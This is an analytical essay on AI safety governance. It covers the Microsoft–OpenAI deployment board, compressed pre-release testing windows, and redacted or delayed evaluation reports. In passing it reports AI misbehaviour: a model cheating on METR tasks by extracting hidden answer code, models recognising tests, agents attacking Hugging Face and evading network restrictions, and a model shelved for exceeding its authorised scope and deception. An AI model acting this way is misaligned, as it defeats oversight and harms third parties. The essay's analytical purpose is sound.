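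Sutskever had included the accusation in a memo to OpenAI's independent directors before they dismissed Altman. Under oath in October 2025, he said he got the information from Murati and had believed her. His testimony adds little to hers. He had not checked the information with Jason Kwon, the executive whose opinion Altman had allegedly misreported, and he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the board or whether Altman had wanted it to.

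Murati could testify directly to what Altman told her, but whether his statement was false depends on what the lawyers had advised. It is also unclear whether GPT-4 Turbo needed approval at all. The companies set their thresholds by capability, and a cheaper version of a model the board had already reviewed might be no more capable. But changes that make a model faster can also alter its behaviour, and wider use increases the number of people who could misuse it. If the board's remit covered only new levels of capability, OpenAI could have had a reasonable case for an exemption, even if Altman misdescribed the legal advice.

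The India test took place about a year before OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo, though some accounts of the trial seem to confuse the two episodes and say that GPT-4 Turbo launched in India. Microsoft reportedly went ahead without clearance in India. In the GPT-4 Turbo dispute, the head of OpenAI allegedly tried to avoid review, and the testimony doesn't show that Microsoft asked for this. Microsoft was also a defendant in the case, and Lopatto observed that its lawyers repeatedly asked witnesses to confirm that Microsoft had not been present at the events they described.

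### Bing Chat and the GPT-4 system card

Microsoft opened Bing Chat, which ran on a GPT-4 model, to a limited group of users on 7 February 2023. OpenAI announced GPT-4 and published its system card 35 days later, on 14 March. People in India had used GPT-4 through Bing in 2022, more than ten weeks before the system card was published.

Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, soon published a conversation in which the chatbot told him that it wanted to escape the search engine and that it loved him. Microsoft found that very long conversations could confuse the system and limited conversations to five exchanges. It then widened access while the system card was still unpublished. On 22 February it began bringing the chatbot to phones, according to the Associated Press report *Despite strange A.I. behavior and major fixes Microsoft is bringing its Bing* (Fortune, 2023).

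OpenAI reportedly urged Microsoft to wait before launching Bing Chat. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft ignored OpenAI's warning about launching unfinished Bing Chat service*, Microsoft launched despite being warned that the chatbot was not ready. This is a press report, not an admission by either company. It matches the reported advice about India, and in both cases the distributor was in more of a hurry than the developer.

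During those 35 days, users could see how the chatbot behaved but could not look up OpenAI's test results for the underlying model. They also had no official confirmation that the model was GPT-4, and IBTimes UK described it as GPT-3.5, the older model behind ChatGPT.

OpenAI's testing had covered dangers that an ordinary conversation would not reveal. Outside specialists had compared GPT-4 with search engines as a source of information for people trying to develop or obtain weapons, including biological and chemical ones. In some cases, GPT-4 shortened the research by several hours without making it less accurate. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 alone was not enough to let someone build such a weapon, but that it made hard-to-find public information easier to get.

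In hacking tests, GPT-4 could explain some security flaws in short pieces of software but was poor at building attacks that used them. It could draft realistic messages to trick a person if given background knowledge about them. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, found early versions of the model ineffective at copying themselves and gathering resources without human help.

The missing card mattered most to people who had to judge the model for others, such as researchers, journalists and companies deciding whether to let staff use Bing. They could not compare Microsoft's assurances with the developer's findings. Most ordinary users would probably not have read the card, and it would not have told them how Bing would behave, because Microsoft had connected the model to web search and added its own instructions and filters.

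Microsoft covered the product in a separate paper. In the April 2023 edition, Microsoft (2023) counts an answer as "grounded" if search results, fact-checked information or the recent conversation support it. A user therefore needed OpenAI's documents to learn what the model could do and Microsoft's to learn what the safeguards in Bing did.

No public evidence shows that Microsoft asked OpenAI to delay the card. A simpler explanation is that OpenAI published the card with its own launch, which came after Microsoft's. OpenAI may also have wanted to keep the name GPT-4 for its own announcement, though that is an inference from incentives. When a developer times its safety report to its own release and a partner releases first, the public uses the model before the report is available. The two companies could have prevented this by agreeing to publish the card when the model first became available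 to the public in either company's product.

### Why Microsoft was more careful with Grok 4

While preparing to sell Grok 4, a model from Musk's company xAI, through Azure in 2025, Microsoft ran its own tests and then offered the model only to selected customers in a restricted preview. xAI had already released Grok 4 to its own users, so Microsoft's caution slowed sales through Azure but not the public release. The case still shows that a distributor can test another company's model and act on the results without a joint board.

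Brand risk may be part of the reason. In July 2025, shortly before Grok 4 came out, xAI's chatbot posted antisemitic messages on X, so any business customer could see the danger of an embarrassing answer. But brand risk cannot be the whole reason, because concern for its reputation should have made Microsoft more careful with Bing, which carried its own name, than with Grok. Microsoft may have done less when Bing was tested in India because the danger was still hypothetical and few people knew about the test.

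Competition probably explains more. In early 2023 Microsoft was trying to win search users from Google with a model no rival had, and every month of delay would have shortened that lead. By 2025 Azure sold many models, including OpenAI's. A customer who could not get Grok 4 could buy another model from Microsoft, so Microsoft had little to lose by waiting.

The contracts differed too. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology let it build GPT-4 into a product before OpenAI had launched the model, and the joint board was supposed to control that early use. With Grok 4, Microsoft was deciding whether to sell a model already on the market. Its terms with xAI are not public, so it is unclear whether Microsoft had promised a launch date or was free to decide for itself.

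Microsoft had also gained experience. By late 2023 it was setting up a process for its AI Red Team, specialists separate from the product teams, to test every generative AI product it classed as high-risk. The trouble with Bing Chat may have encouraged this. One fast release and one slow one are not enough to show which of these reasons mattered most, but they suggest that a distributor's caution depends on how much it would lose by delaying. If so, developers and the public can rely least on that caution when a model gives the distributor a lead over its rivals.

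### Whether the joint board still exists

It is not publicly clear whether the Deployment Safety Board still operates. Both companies wrote in 2023 that its work might change. OpenAI planned to use lessons from the GPT-4 review in designing its Preparedness Framework and said the roles of both the board and the framework "may evolve".

OpenAI has since described its release decisions mainly in terms of its own review bodies. In a letter to Altman, two members of the US Congress, Warren and Trahan, cite an OpenAI statement that the Safety Advisory Group was already advising on deployments in May 2024. OpenAI says its board's Safety and Security Committee then reviewed the safety assessment of o1, a model released later that year. These reviews could have replaced the joint board or run alongside it.

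The case for a board shared with one distributor is weaker now that OpenAI can sell through other clouds. A joint board with Microsoft would not bind Amazon or any other distributor unless OpenAI wrote the same condition into each contract. OpenAI could also avoid a repeat of the India test by withholding a model from every distributor until it had finished its own review, though a partner that needs time to prepare its product would probably resist.

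In September 2026, Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and the boards of OpenAI and its non-profit parent (Axios, *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board*, 2026). Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center and has experience of outside testing. The committee can halt a release, but whether that power extends to a distributor that already has the model depends on contracts that the companies have not published.

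## How launch dates fix the time left for testing

A fixed launch date can shorten safety testing even if nobody decides to shorten it. Developers test the finished version of a model after training, so if training runs late and the launch date doesn't change, testers have less time. For example, if a company plans to finish training on 1 September and launch on 29 September, its testers have four weeks. If training ends two weeks late, they have only two weeks.

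Running the tests takes only part of that time. Staff also have to work out whether an odd score comes from the model or a faulty test, fix the problems they find, and test again. Reviewers then need time to read the evidence before they advise on release. A short window probably affects these later steps most, because they cannot start until the first results are in.

Testing an early checkpoint gives evaluators more time, but further training may change the model. It may become better at refusing harmful requests, or it may become more capable, so that the early test understates the danger. OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* includes results from a "near-final" checkpoint and warns that exact figures may differ for the version in use. A developer can check for differences by repeating the most important tests on the final version, but this work also has to be done in the last days before launch.

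### Test windows since GPT-4

Critics of short tests often compare them with the six months OpenAI allowed for GPT-4. *OpenAI’s red team* (Murgia, 2023) reports that OpenAI hired 50 academics and other experts to attack the model in that period, and that each spent between 10 and 40 hours on it. Together they spent 500 to 2,000 hours. Forty hours is one week of full-time work, so each person did less testing than the six-month figure suggests.

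The long testing period still helped, because OpenAI used the experts' findings to retrain the model and the experts could then test it again. Lauren Kahn, who examined how GPT-4 might help with a cyberattack on military systems, found its answers considerably safer by the end, as did other security testers. A tester who spends the same 40 hours in the last week before launch can find the same problems, but the developer has little time to correct them.

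OpenAI's leaders set the launch date for GPT-4o, released in May 2024, before the safety results were in. OpenAI also invited employees to a launch party before testing began, according to a *Washington Post* article in the Sun Journal. Testers then completed the evaluations for catastrophic risks in one week. It was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its new Preparedness Framework, and one person familiar with the work said, "We basically failed at the process."

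The party is fairly weak evidence, since companies often plan events before they know whether a product will be ready. A representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, which ran the tests, gave better evidence when he admitted that the timing had been "squeezed", though he maintained that a week was enough to complete them. The employees who complained had also expected GPT-4o to pass, so they were objecting to how OpenAI treated the process. They did not claim that it had released a model it knew to be dangerous.

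OpenAI had prepared for the short testing period. Its staff rehearsed the tests before the model was ready and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. They also warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to analyse the results. In April the team agreed with company leaders, including Mira Murati, that OpenAI would launch an earlier version it had already tested if the new one produced alarming results. This fallback was sensible because it let the company keep its launch date without committing to an untested model, but it still relied on the testers finding any serious problem within the week.

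OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners" and would allow more time in future. OpenAI also held back some features, including the new voice function, which was not due until the autumn because safety tests were continuing, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*. OpenAI could therefore delay part of the product while keeping the launch date for the rest.

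Complaints continued after the promise of more time. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that testers of OpenAI's newest models were getting days, down from months. The newspaper had spoken to eight people, some of them OpenAI staff and others outside testers, according to JikGuard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that some had less than a week. At the time, o3 was awaiting release.

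METR also had little time for testing that spring. It received an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 a week before the model's release in February. METR (2025) considered large risks from the model unlikely, but based this mainly on its general knowledge of leading models and did not think its own tests could rule such risks out. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that METR evaluated o3 and the smaller o4-mini "in a relatively short time" and with only simple software for letting the models act on tasks. METR expected that more effort would have produced higher scores, so a short capability test can make a model seem less capable, and therefore safer, than it is.

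OpenAI had much more time to test its 2026 releases than outside testers did. The company found on 7 August that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It gathered more evidence before launching Astra 27 days later. SecureBio, an outside tester, got four business days for its biology tests.

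| Model | Released | Testers | Time available | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 50 outside experts, part-time | Six months | Murgia |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | OpenAI's preparedness team | One week | Sun Journal |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | One week before release, on an earlier checkpoint | METR |
| o3 | April 2025 | OpenAI staff and outside testers | Days, for some less than a week | City AM, from the *Financial Times* |
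| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | "A relatively short time" | TechCrunch |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2026 | METR | Not published; METR had the final checkpoint | METR |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | OpenAI, cybersecurity | At least 27 days | Calculated from OpenAI's dates |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | SecureBio, biology | Four business days of an agreed five | SecureBio, as NPR reported |

These figures do not show a clear trend. The GPT-4 row covers part-time work with retraining in between, the GPT-4o row covers only the tests for catastrophic risks, and the o3 row relies on anonymous sources. OpenAI has since replaced the models and procedures in the cases up to 2025. But outside testers had a week or less in most of the later cases with a published testing time.

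OpenAI's main reply in 2025 was that automation had made testing faster. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. A former technical employee called it bad practice to test checkpoints instead of the finished model. OpenAI answered that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final versions.

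Automation works well for tests that a computer can run and score, such as thousands of attempts to get past a safeguard, but it helps less with work that needs specialists. To learn how much help a determined criminal could get from a model, testers may have to build a special dataset and train the model further on it, which is called fine-tuning. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. OpenAI replied that no standard required fine-tuning and that it documented its methods openly.

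### How many failures a short test can miss

A simple calculation shows why time matters when a failure is rare. Suppose testers try to make a model give forbidden instructions and it refuses every time. If its true failure rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the probability of seeing no failure in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate reasonably compatible with that result, set this probability to 5% and solve for *p*:

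*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. For large *n* it is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the testers manage ten attempts a day, the bound falls as follows:

| Days of testing | Attempts, with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | 9.5% |
| 4 | 40 | 7.2% |
| 5 | 50 | 5.8% |
| 30 | 300 | 1.0% |

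A model that fails once in every eleven attempts has about a 6% chance of passing the three-day test without a failure, but would almost certainly fail at least once in 30 days. The bound is not an estimate of how often the model fails, and the testers can't tell whether a model that passed the three-day test would ever fail. Even the 1% bound allows up to 10,000 failures in a million attempts, which could matter a great deal if each failure gave someone instructions for a weapon.

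OpenAI's point about automation is persuasive here. A program that makes 100 attempts a day reaches 300 in three days, which gives the same 1% bound as a month of testing at ten a day. The bound depends on the number of independent attempts, so time matters only because it limits that number.

Real attempts are seldom independent, though. Fifty rewordings of one trick may all fail for the same reason, which is little evidence that a different trick would fail. Automated testing can produce many such near-copies. Attackers also have more time than testers and can learn from each other, so a model that resists most attacks in testing may resist fewer after release.

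The calculation also assumes that testers can recognise a failure. The result of METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how cheating was scored. METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure reliable, and more attempts of the same kind would not have settled how to score the cheating.

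The model also has to behave in the test as it would in ordinary use. According to *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2*, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6, the subject of a February 2026 system card, could often tell a test from real use, even when it did not say so. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, could not produce meaningful results for the same model because the model was too aware of being tested. Three hundred clean results from a model that recognises the test would be weak evidence of how it acts elsewhere. Designing a more realistic test may take longer than running the original one.

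The bound applies only to the version the testers had. If the developer trains the model further, the count of clean attempts should, strictly speaking, restart from zero, though most of the evidence may still be useful if the change is small.

### Partners and rivals

None of the published accounts of the short testing windows names an investor, distributor or customer who hurried a release, unlike the reports on Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India.

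For GPT-4o, the evidence suggests that OpenAI's own leaders chose the launch date. William Saunders, a research engineer who had left OpenAI that February, said he had seen a pattern of rushed safety work at the company "in service of meeting the shipping date", according to the Sun Journal. He did not say who had chosen the dates.

The *Financial Times* sources attributed the haste over o3 to competition, saying OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. One person who had worked on testing the model also pointed to customers, saying "because there is more demand for it, they want it out faster", as quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again*. The quotation supports the claim that strong market demand gives a developer a commercial reason to hurry, but not that a large customer demanded a particular date.

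An investor or partner who wants a fast launch has little reason to ask for one if executives are already responding to a rival's release date. This makes partner pressure hard to find in the record, but it also means that testing periods would probably stay short even if partners had no influence.

### California's complaint against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed his lawsuit over the July attack on Hugging Face on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI's culture favours growth over safety, and that the company failed to follow its own policies and "consistently and aggressively moved forward with testing" despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times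 during testing.

The state makes these claims "based on information and belief", and no court has ruled on them. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said in response that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. According to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, he said OpenAI took misalignment seriously, had published detailed technical and independent reports, and had strengthened its safeguards since the attack.

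The allegations are about unsafe testing more than too little testing. Bonta alleges that OpenAI ran experiments on dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. If he is right, a company in a hurry can spend less time preparing the test environment as well as less time testing. An isolated environment takes time to build, and OpenAI has said that meeting stricter security standards after the attack caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

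The complaint's passages on growth and speed do not link the attack to a particular launch date or partner. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to make its testing and development safe and to pay for its violations. The state complains that OpenAI has so far answered its subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. Records of internal discussions about deadlines would be more useful for finding out whether there was such a link.

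### The delays of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic also postponed work in 2026, even though doing so put them at some disadvantage. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In this stage of training, a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August.

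OpenAI said it had also delayed parts of Astra's development and release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks. A White House official said OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily. Nothing in these accounts suggests that Microsoft or another partner asked for the delay or resisted it.

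A delay to training does not automatically give outside testers more time. OpenAI used the August pause mainly to strengthen its research environments and monitoring, and SecureBio still lost a day from its short testing window. Two days before the launch, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it was still carrying out a new wave of attacks on the model's safeguards. The pause is good evidence that OpenAI would accept a later date for safety reasons, but weaker evidence that the last stage of testing became less rushed.

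The September pause added less testing time than calendar time because it covered some evaluations as well as training. On 20 September, an agent in training got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The company then stopped using its most capable models with tools, including in training and testing.

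OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence that test results can override a launch date. The company had planned to release the model in October but shelved it after internal tests. It announced this on 28 September, the day before its annual developer conference, where a new model would have been welcome. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users what it had done, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*.

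The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which Jain did not identify. The model was also less "lazy" when a task became difficult, an improvement customers would value. But a model that keeps trying may also be more likely to act without permission. OpenAI had to weigh the improvement against that risk, and it scrapped the launch over safety concerns.

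Withdrawing the model may have hurt OpenAI's business less than it seems, because the company had launched GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier and its customers and distributors already had a new flagship model. OpenAI might find it harder to withdraw a model when a rival is ahead and it has nothing else to sell. There is no visible sign that a partner influenced this decision either. OpenAI credited its own tests, though a wish to avoid another public incident during several investigations could also have contributed.

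Anthropic's delay came earlier in a model's development. On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that the company would postpone the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wanted time to improve security and alignment, and said no particular incident had prompted the decision. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had withdrawn a pledge to pause training if a model's capabilities exceeded the company's ability to control them.

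Amodei called the six-week delay to the start of training substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay helps testers only if Anthropic doesn't try to recover the time before launch, which is a concern given the company's pace. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). If new models arrive twice as often, outside evaluators must work faster, hire more people or test fewer models.

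Anthropic's shares rose 15.9%, to $106.45, on the day it announced the training delay, eleven days after the company went public, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Investors may have been reacting to other news, or to Amodei's call, in the essay announcing the delay, for rules that would slow his competitors too. One day's trading is not enough to separate these explanations, but it gives executives who expect investors to sell at the first sign of a delay at least one counterexample.

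## How results are delayed, edited or withheld

A developer can publish the results of its own safety tests late or not at all, and a contract may let it remove parts of an outside evaluator's report or block it. Evaluators also sometimes soften their own reports because they depend on developers for access.

### Late and missing reports

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and described it as its most capable model yet. Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google still had not published a model card on 9 April. In July 2023 Google had promised the White House a report on every major public release more powerful than the existing state of the art. The reports were to cover safety evaluations and adversarial testing results. Google made similar promises under a G7 code of conduct later that year and at a summit in Seoul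 in May 2024.

Google said it had tested the model before release and that the model card was "forthcoming". If so, Google already had results that users could not read. The company did not say whether UK or US government institutes had tested the model.

That year, OpenAI had also published the system card for its Deep Research product weeks after releasing the product. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Nolan and Kahn that companies were under growing pressure to be first and fastest. Her explanation concerns competition between companies, and the article names no investor or customer who wanted a card held back. The cards may have been late only because the staff who write them were busy with the launches.

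OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6 Astra on launch day in September 2026. Outside reviews of developers' safety claims had some of the longest delays after a model's release that year. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, and METR (2026) published its review of the company's Sabotage Risk Report 35 days later, on 12 March. Anthropic's report assessed whether the model might act on its own and contribute to a catastrophe, for example by undermining safety research or hiding weaknesses in code.

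METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) gives the dates of each step:

| Date in 2026 | Step | Days after release |
|---|---|---|
| 11 February | Anthropic gives METR a draft of its report | 6 |
| 25 February | METR sends Anthropic a draft review | 20 |
| 3 March | Anthropic sends METR a revised report | 26 |
| 4 March | METR submits its review for Anthropic's approval | 27 |
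| 12 March | METR publishes | 35 |

Anthropic's approval took at most eight of the 35 days. The review was late mainly because METR started it after the release, so it could not have influenced the decision to release the model.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Opus 4.6's actions leading to a catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". But it said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. A late review can therefore use evidence that does not exist at launch, but the public is exposed to the risk while that evidence accumulates.

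METR (2026) took longer to review another Anthropic document, the February 2026 Risk Report. It examined the section on the danger of AI automating research and development, which covered Opus 4.6 and less capable models. METR published the review on 8 May, 92 days after the release of Opus 4.6.

The dates in METR's catalogue, in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, show how much the delay varies for its own model evaluations:

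| Model | Launch | METR's report | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 7 August 2024 | 86 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 30 October 2024 | 132 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 4 April 2025 | 39 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 November 2025 | 19 November 2025 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 | 22 September 2026 | 0 |

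METR can publish on launch day when a developer gives it early access. The catalogue does not include reasons for the longer gaps between launch and publication. METR may have started some of those evaluations late or spent longer on them.

### Review rights and redactions

METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, as it later did for its report on GPT-5.6 Sol. The two reports carry almost identical notes on independence. In a footnote to the Codex-Max report, METR adds that OpenAI had "the legal right to block" any finding about risk that rested on confidential information. It warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

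METR says it had "an informal understanding" with OpenAI that the company would check the reports for confidential material and would not judge their conclusions. It says OpenAI's review did not lead it to change the conclusions, takeaways or tone of either report. According to the note on Sol, METR could also publish any part of the evaluation that relied only on now-public information. But an informal understanding would give METR little protection in a dispute over an alarming result, because OpenAI could still enforce the contract.

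In its Codex-Max evaluation, METR concluded that over the following six months, OpenAI's models would probably still fail more than half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person over 20 hours. OpenAI supplied confidential information that made METR more confident in that conclusion. If the information had instead suggested that the models would manage much longer tasks, OpenAI could probably have used its legal right to stop METR from publishing a conclusion based on it.

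OpenAI's review of METR's earlier report on GPT-5 led to three cuts. Lucas Sato, a METR staff member, listed them on the discussion forum LessWrong:

- further details and exact wording of an "assurance checklist"
- some longer extracts from the model's reasoning
- some context about an interim report that METR had given OpenAI on 1 August 2025, six days before publication.

Sato said that none of these cuts affected METR's conclusions or tone. He also thought such a review was reasonable for a public report not intended as formal oversight.

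The cut to the checklist did not change METR's conclusion, but it left readers less able to check one of the reasons for it. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that OpenAI's answers to the checklist made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. In the Codex-Max report, METR published a table summarising OpenAI's answers and said it had not verified them. OpenAI had told METR, for example, that it had not trained the model directly to hide misaligned reasoning. A summary like this keeps the exact wording private but lets readers see which claims they have to take on trust.

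Anthropic let METR read the full Sabotage Risk Report for Opus 4.6, including five passages it had removed from the public version. Anthropic said it had removed four of them to protect intellectual property and the fifth for public safety. METR found the intellectual property reason accurate for most of the four, but said one contained no intellectual property and was only commercially sensitive. For the fifth, METR would have also cited operational security.

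METR read the five redacted passages, which readers still cannot see. It thought that publishing any of them would have had some downside for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk, although it thought Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little downside. The redacted information did not greatly influence METR's conclusions.

METR judged the redactions by their scope, the stated reasons for them, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether they affected any of METR's substantive disagreements with the report. It had used the same four criteria in its review of Anthropic's pilot report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 (METR, 2025).

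These criteria apply to passages a developer has written and then removed. A developer can also leave information out from the start, which leaves no visible gap. Anthropic told METR privately about problems with the method of one experiment, which tested how well Opus 4.6 could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed. It said the model probably performed worse than reported. METR disclosed this in its review but did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave such information out of its own report.

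A developer's wording can also hide part of a result. Anthropic reported that none of 16 staff members thought Opus 4.6 could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. At first, three had said this was likely and two that it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them and that Anthropic's wording somewhat overstated the result. Anthropic had published the original answers in the model's system card, but people who read only the risk report would have missed them.

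Anthropic could also veto METR's review, but it let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so a veto would have been hard to hide. METR made only one change because of Anthropic's approval process, rephrasing a minor criticism to reveal less about how training had changed between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. METR says the missing information was not essential to any major conclusion.

METR published two versions of its review, so readers can see the effect of Anthropic's other feedback. The later version omits two significant and six minor criticisms because Anthropic revised its own report in response to them. Readers can compare the two versions and judge whether Anthropic answered the criticisms. METR recommends the earlier version, which assesses the report as Anthropic first submitted it.

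Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their internal AI systems for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The developers could redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves, but they gave up the right to approve the final text. METR sent them a draft as a courtesy a week before the planned publication date.

METR states at the top of the report that, except where the text notes otherwise, there was "no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions". The statement does not give the number of redactions. METR acknowledges that deciding what was important was subjective, and that some interesting supporting details were redacted without any note.

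### When evaluators hold back

METR and Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI agreed at the outset that the researchers could publish the general scope and terms of their work, but kept the right to redact any other non-public information. The researchers' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 excerpts of the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the researchers paraphrased other excerpts and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets.

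OpenAI also commented on the rest of the text, and in response the researchers edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. They worried that a critical report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They say this worry "impacted judgment calls" in drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive claims and conclusions.

This is unusually good evidence of self-restraint because it comes from the evaluators. It does not show that OpenAI threatened to withdraw access or that a major finding was left out. But the earlier drafts are not public, so readers cannot tell which sentences the evaluators softened.

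METR describes similar choices in its Frontier Risk Report. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions because it wanted to keep good relations with the companies. In some cases it left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. A careful evaluator might drop a weak claim anyway, but those comparisons would be especially useful to customers and investors choosing between developers.

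Evaluators have a reasonable case for some restraint. OpenAI gave the Hugging Face investigators more than a thousand transcripts of its agents' work, which they could not have obtained without its cooperation. If a milder tone persuades another developer to open its records after an accident, the public may learn more overall. But evaluators may keep making such concessions to protect access they never fully use. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know, "whether explicitly or implicitly", that their privileged access "comes at a cost".

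### Which cuts the developers' reasons justify

Developers usually say they withhold information to prevent misuse, protect their security or keep trade secrets. These are good reasons to remove particular details, but they seldom justify withholding a whole result.

Preventing misuse can justify removing the steps of a successful attack on a safeguard, because a criminal could copy them, but it is a weaker reason for hiding how often the attack worked. The commitments Google made in Seoul allowed companies to withhold information that would increase risk, or whose commercial sensitivity was out of proportion to the public benefit of releasing it, though companies were still supposed to share the details with their home governments. These exceptions could have justified gaps in Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card, but hardly the lack of a card, and Google did not cite them in its statement.

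Security concerns can justify withholding details of how a company guards its systems, because an intruder could use them. METR's suggested label for the fifth Opus 4.6 redaction is helpful because readers who saw only "public safety" might think the passage described a danger from the model itself.

Trade secrets are harder to assess because a fact that would help a rival may also help the public judge a risk. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions. Reuters also saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. A broad definition of confidential information in such a contract could cover an embarrassing test score as well as a training method.

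Trade secrecy is a plausible reason for limiting raw reasoning excerpts in the Hugging Face report, because a rival might learn from them how OpenAI trains its models. Paraphrasing kept much of the excerpts' meaning. Secrecy doesn't explain the edits to emphasis and tone, though some of those edits may have made the report fairer or clearer.

Anthropic made more serious cuts to METR's later study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR worked on the study from August to October 2026 with deep access to internal data. The terms let METR publish its overall conclusions on risk freely. But Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR considered most informative, according to METR's statement, which appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help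 other AI developers.

METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal, especially because much of the hidden evidence could be interpreted in several ways. According to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further acceleration. Without it, readers cannot check whether the acceleration is likely to continue.

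Anthropic's reason for the cuts is plausible, because a rival would want to know how the company had sped up its research. But it doesn't justify withholding the evidence from everyone outside the company, since Anthropic could show it to a government or to a second evaluator bound by confidentiality. Pressure from investors is a weaker explanation. Anthropic was preparing to list its shares at the time, but investors might have welcomed evidence of faster research.

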